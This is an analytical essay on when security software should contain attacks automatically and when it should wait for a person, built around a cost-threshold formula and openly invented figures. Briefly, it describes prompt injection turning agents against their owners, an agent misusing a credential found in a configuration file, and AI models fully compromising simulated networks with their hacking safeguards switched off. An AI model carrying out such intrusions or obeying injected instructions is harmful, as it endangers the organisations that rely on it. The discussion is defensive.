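Joe Slowik, a director at the alerting company Dataminr, told a security conference in June 2026 that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Slowik's example was React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers were exploiting within hours, while a team without AI might have needed days to write a report on how to respond. That is a good reason to let AI gather and summarise evidence, but it doesn't show that software should make the decision. Slowik expects people to keep making decisions with AI's help.

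Kanaiya Vasani of ExtraHop, which sells network detection software, told ReversingLabs that passing alerts up through two or three levels of analysts can take hours or days, and that this can't work against attackers who find and exploit a weakness in seconds. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warned that attackers could "move at machine speed and greater scale", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the planned Cyber Shield would include agents that defend against attacks in real time.

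*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes the best case against the need for machine-speed defence. Fast attacks don't require AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. The defence is often held up by other departments rather than by the analyst. In many organisations the SOC can't carry out repairs itself, so these departments have to discuss the incident first, and containment may take days. Faster detection then saves little time, as in Schwartau's example.

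This is a strong objection to buying a faster way to read alerts, but it supports automatic containment, which removes the delay MalwareTech complains about. MalwareTech wants software to quarantine a machine immediately after certain alerts.

In September, MalwareTech also called AI-run attacks extremely rare. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise since then, affecting organisations in several sectors. The intelligence firm Infrawatch has counted 8,105 machines running AI attack frameworks, though some may belong to legitimate testers. However common AI-run attacks are, the argument for acting without waiting holds as long as some attacks are too fast to allow a delay, such as a 2-megabyte upload that takes a sixth of a second.

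### Accurate enough for which response?

Some kinds of alert are nearly always right, even when the average precision across all kinds is 1% and 99 of every 100 automatic responses would interrupt harmless work. MalwareTech gives the example of credential dumping. When someone from the IT department logs in to an employee's Windows machine remotely, a process called LSASS may keep a hash of their password in memory. An intruder who copies the hash can often use it to log in to other machines without learning the password. Ordinary users have no reason to read that memory, so MalwareTech argues that the system should respond to an alert about it by isolating the machine and locking the credentials at once.

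An attempt to use a decoy credential is about as reliable a signal. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, recommends automatically ending the session or revoking credentials when this happens on a critical system.

Sophos' records of blocked credential access suggest that agents may be making some of these alerts less trustworthy. The browsing skill in those records doesn't access LSASS, so MalwareTech's example may still hold. A company should check a rule against its own recent alerts before letting the rule isolate anything.

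Some attacks raise no alert until it is too late. GitGuardian describes an agent that reads a valid key from a configuration file and then calls the service it unlocks. Each step looks normal, and the agent has already used the key by the time the sequence looks suspicious, so a faster response can't make up for the delay before the alert.

Automated response also requires an organisation to know which machines it has and what depends on them. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* warns that without this knowledge, AI-driven defence becomes "automated guesswork". The organisation can't estimate how likely an alert is to be real, or what a mistaken response would interrupt.

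### Comparing a wrong response with a late one

Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that in medical, industrial and public-sector systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. MalwareTech, thinking of office machines, makes the opposing point that anyone can reconnect a laptop, but "you can't un-ransom a network". Both are right about the systems they have in mind. For each response it might automate, a company needs a way to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from failing to act in time.

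Let p be the probability that an alert is real. L is the extra loss from waiting for a person, which means the loss that acting now would avoid. C is the cost of acting when the alert is false. If the software waits, the expected loss is pL. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The software should therefore act when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

C covers only false alarms, because in a real attack a person would have ordered the same response a little later and the interruption would have happened anyway.

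The figures in these examples are invented:

| Response | C | L | Act if p is above | At 1% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent's session | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% | Act automatically |
| Block one outgoing connection from a production cluster | $2,000 | $600,000 | 0.3% | Act automatically |
| Isolate the whole production cluster | $200,000 | $1 million | 16.7% | Ask a person first |

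If an alert has a 1% chance of being real and concerns one session, waiting has an expected loss of $500, while pausing the session costs about $50. If the alert concerns the cluster, waiting has an expected loss of $10,000, while isolating the cluster costs $198,000. The software can still block the suspicious connection automatically while a person decides whether to isolate the cluster. L is lower for this narrower block because an intruder may have other ways to continue.

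Rough estimates are often enough, and here a 20% error in either one wouldn't change the choice. At 1% precision, pausing the session is still the better choice as long as L is at least $4,950, and isolating the cluster is still the worse choice as long as L is at most $19.8 million.

Better evidence can change whether the software should isolate the cluster without asking. In the earlier example of two detectors, adding the second raised precision from 1% to 49%, which is high enough for the software to act alone. If the second detector repeated more of the first one's mistakes, precision rose to only 9%, and the software should page someone instead.

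L also depends on how quickly a person would respond. If an engineer on duty can decide within two minutes, L might be only $100,000, which raises the threshold for isolating the cluster to 66.7%. If nobody is on duty and the attack would run until morning, L might be $5 million and the threshold 3.8%, so it is reasonable to give software more authority at night.

Acting immediately can be expensive even when it is the better choice. The company with 10 million tool calls a day gets about 10,000 false alerts, and pausing a session for each would cost $500,000 a day, much less than the $4.95 million it would lose by waiting on the 99 real alerts. But cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would save $450,000 a day, so the rule doesn't justify keeping a poor detector.

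### False alarms that an attacker provokes

The rule assumes that p depends only on the detector, but an attacker who can set off false alarms can change it. Suppose another company gets 99 false alerts and one real one each day. Pausing a session for every alert costs it $4,950 a day in false alarms, while waiting costs it $50,000. If an attacker can provoke more than 901 extra false alerts a day, automatic pausing costs more than the attack it prevents.

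Limiting the rate of automatic responses is better than turning them off as soon as alerts increase, because an attacker may be flooding the detector to get them turned off. If the software can pause at most 200 sessions a day, a flood can cost at most $10,000 a day.

One false alarm can also trigger many responses. In the earlier example, one email with a clumsy injection triggered a pause of all 200 agents that read a mailbox. Each pause costs $50, so C is $10,000. If only one agent would have obeyed the email, L is still $50,000. The threshold then rises from 0.1% to 16.7%, as high as the threshold for isolating the production cluster. Withholding the email instead would cost almost nothing.

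A company can reduce this problem by considering who can produce each signal. An attempt to use a decoy key stored in a private folder is a much safer trigger for a disruptive response than an email that looks like an injection, even if the two signals have had the same precision so far. Anyone on the internet can send such an email, but only someone who has already got into the folder can try the key.

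### Harm that nobody can undo

If an attacker damages files that have good backups, the loss from waiting may be a few hours of restoration work. If L is $2,000, the threshold for pausing a session is 2.4%, so at 1% precision the software should wait. Backups don't help with a leaked customer list, so L stays at $50,000 however well the company responds afterwards.

The threshold for acting also depends on the response. If ending a job instead of pausing it destroys $20,000 of unsaved work, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 28.6%. Software should therefore start with a response that a person can reverse.

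Expected costs are a poor guide to losses that an organisation couldn't survive. A small company that a $10 million leak would bankrupt should count it as worse than 1,000 separate losses of $10,000. The decision is harder in a hospital, where missing an attack or isolating a system by mistake may disable something staff rely on, and either could injure a patient. Putting dollar figures into the formula won't settle which risk to take. The hospital's security team and clinicians need to agree beforehand which connections software may cut, and how staff will work without them.

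### Giving software authority according to the consequences

Several proposals take a similar position without the formula. Sasha Slankamenac told IT-Online that software should need little or no approval for actions that have limited effects and are easy to undo, such as collecting evidence or isolating one endpoint. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what, and some actions should be forbidden. Slankamenac wants permissions, rather than instructions, to enforce these limits, because a model told not to disable an administrator's account will probably comply but might not.

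Slankamenac's suggestion that leaders accept 1% or 2% of automatic actions being wrong fits the formula badly, because it amounts to requiring a p of at least 98%. That threshold makes sense only if a false alarm does about 49 times as much harm as a late response. In the invented figures for pausing a session, a late response does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A fixed limit on errors would rule out many useful responses that do little harm when they are wrong.

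A low limit on mistaken pauses still has merit, though. If 99 of every 100 pauses are mistakes, employees will complain and managers may switch the software off, leaving no protection. The $50 estimate for one pause doesn't include that risk. A company could reduce it by making the most frequent responses barely noticeable, for example by holding one upload for a few seconds instead of pausing the whole session.

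The NCSC has proposed rating defensive actions by risk and automating the safest ones first. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim in *One does not simply defend agentically* that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems political. An attacker can try something and see what breaks, while a defender has to persuade the people who depend on a system that a change won't harm them. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the actions the NCSC would automate first often only advise a person and don't act on a system directly.

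Chismon also points out that nobody yet knows how to prove that an action is "low risk". Before blocking a network route as unused, for example, an organisation has to know every route its clients use. Chismon suggests research into whether AI could establish this from traffic logs, or work out from a program's code every network call the program could make. In the formula, this is the problem of estimating C. Automation should begin with individual agent sessions, because C is easy to estimate for them and hard to estimate for an old production system that nobody fully understands.

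Security vendors generally want software to have more authority. Carignan, the Darktrace executive, argues that an organisation has to stop the damage whether an agent has been hijacked or is making a mistake, so containment shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. That is right for cases like the earlier upload from a developer's laptop. Carignan favours combining several kinds of model that learn what is normal in a particular organisation, rather than letting a language model decide alone. Darktrace sells a product of this kind, and Carignan gives no figures for how often its responses are wrong.

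Even vendors keep people involved in the most disruptive decisions. In Microsoft Perception, a system of security agents released in November 2026, security teams set the limits and approve high-impact actions, according to an article published alongside Carignan's.

### Prevention as the alternative

MalwareTech argues mainly that companies use fast reaction to make up for precautions they never took. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, moves password hashes to a protected area outside the operating system, so an intruder who dumps the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, gets nothing useful. LAPS, another Windows feature, gives each machine a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't give access to the others. Firewalls can also stop employees' machines from connecting directly to one another, which most of them never need to do. These measures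 work however fast the attacker is, and they don't depend on detecting the attack.

The equivalent measures for agents are least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), short-lived credentials and isolation in a sandbox. Once a stolen credential expires, the thief can no longer use it, even if nobody noticed the theft.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked credentials and misconfigured infrastructure among them. The NCSC's annual review covers 337 incidents in which it gave support, and techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that most successful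 attacks used familiar weaknesses and that AI hadn't enabled any new class of attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an exposed application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an exposed remote service.

Companies don't always take precautions that would work. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found more than 64% of them still valid in January 2026. In one credential-theft campaign, over 44% of the compromised developer laptops each yielded more than ten working credentials. GitGuardian benefits from drawing attention to this, but the retest is simple and the result is hard to dismiss. Until companies revoke such credentials, they need some way to respond when an attacker uses one.

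Attackers' models are also getting better at defeating good precautions. MalwareTech was reassured by an April test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview attack a deliberately weak simulated network. The model fully compromised the network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and MalwareTech estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a much harder test, on a simulated network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised that network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

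The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the NCSC cautions that the test isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. That caution matters because, if hardening alone no longer keeps the best models out, a company depends more on noticing them inside its network and acting quickly. The NCSC's advice after the test included fixing vulnerabilities within hours, detecting suspicious activity rapidly and being able to isolate affected systems.

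The November judgement also concerns attacks that use AI against ordinary organisations, and it applies much less to attacks on a company's own agents. An agent that prepares customer reports needs working credentials for the customer list while it does the job. Least privilege can keep it away from the payroll, but a prompt injection can still misuse the access it needs. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so an inline check on what the agent sends out remains useful even in a well-run company.

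Few of the people quoted here would choose only one approach. The NCSC expects that AI-run defence will in time be the best way to counter AI-run attacks, but wants organisations to get the basics right while that defence matures. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in an NCSC statement in August that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", and called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends more automation alongside prompt patching and fewer exposed systems.

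Prevention also affects the decision, because it lowers both p and L. Suppose the company with 10 million daily tool calls takes precautions that stop 90% of attacks before they reach its detector. The detector then raises about 10 true alerts a day but still 10,000 false ones, so precision falls from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold for pausing a session. If narrower permissions also reduce L from $50,000 to $5,000, the threshold rises to 1%, and the company should stop pausing sessions automatically for these alerts.

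With these invented figures, waiting for a person cost $4.95 million a day before the precautions, and automatic pausing cost about $500,000. With the precautions, waiting would cost about $50,000 a day. The precautions would therefore save more than automatic pausing did, if they cost less than $450,000 a day.

The agent that needs the whole customer list is an exception, since its L is still $50,000. Pausing its session at every alert would roughly break even. But holding a suspicious upload for a few seconds while a slower check runs might cost $1 when the alert is false. That puts the threshold at 0.002%, so the harness should still hold the upload without asking anyone.
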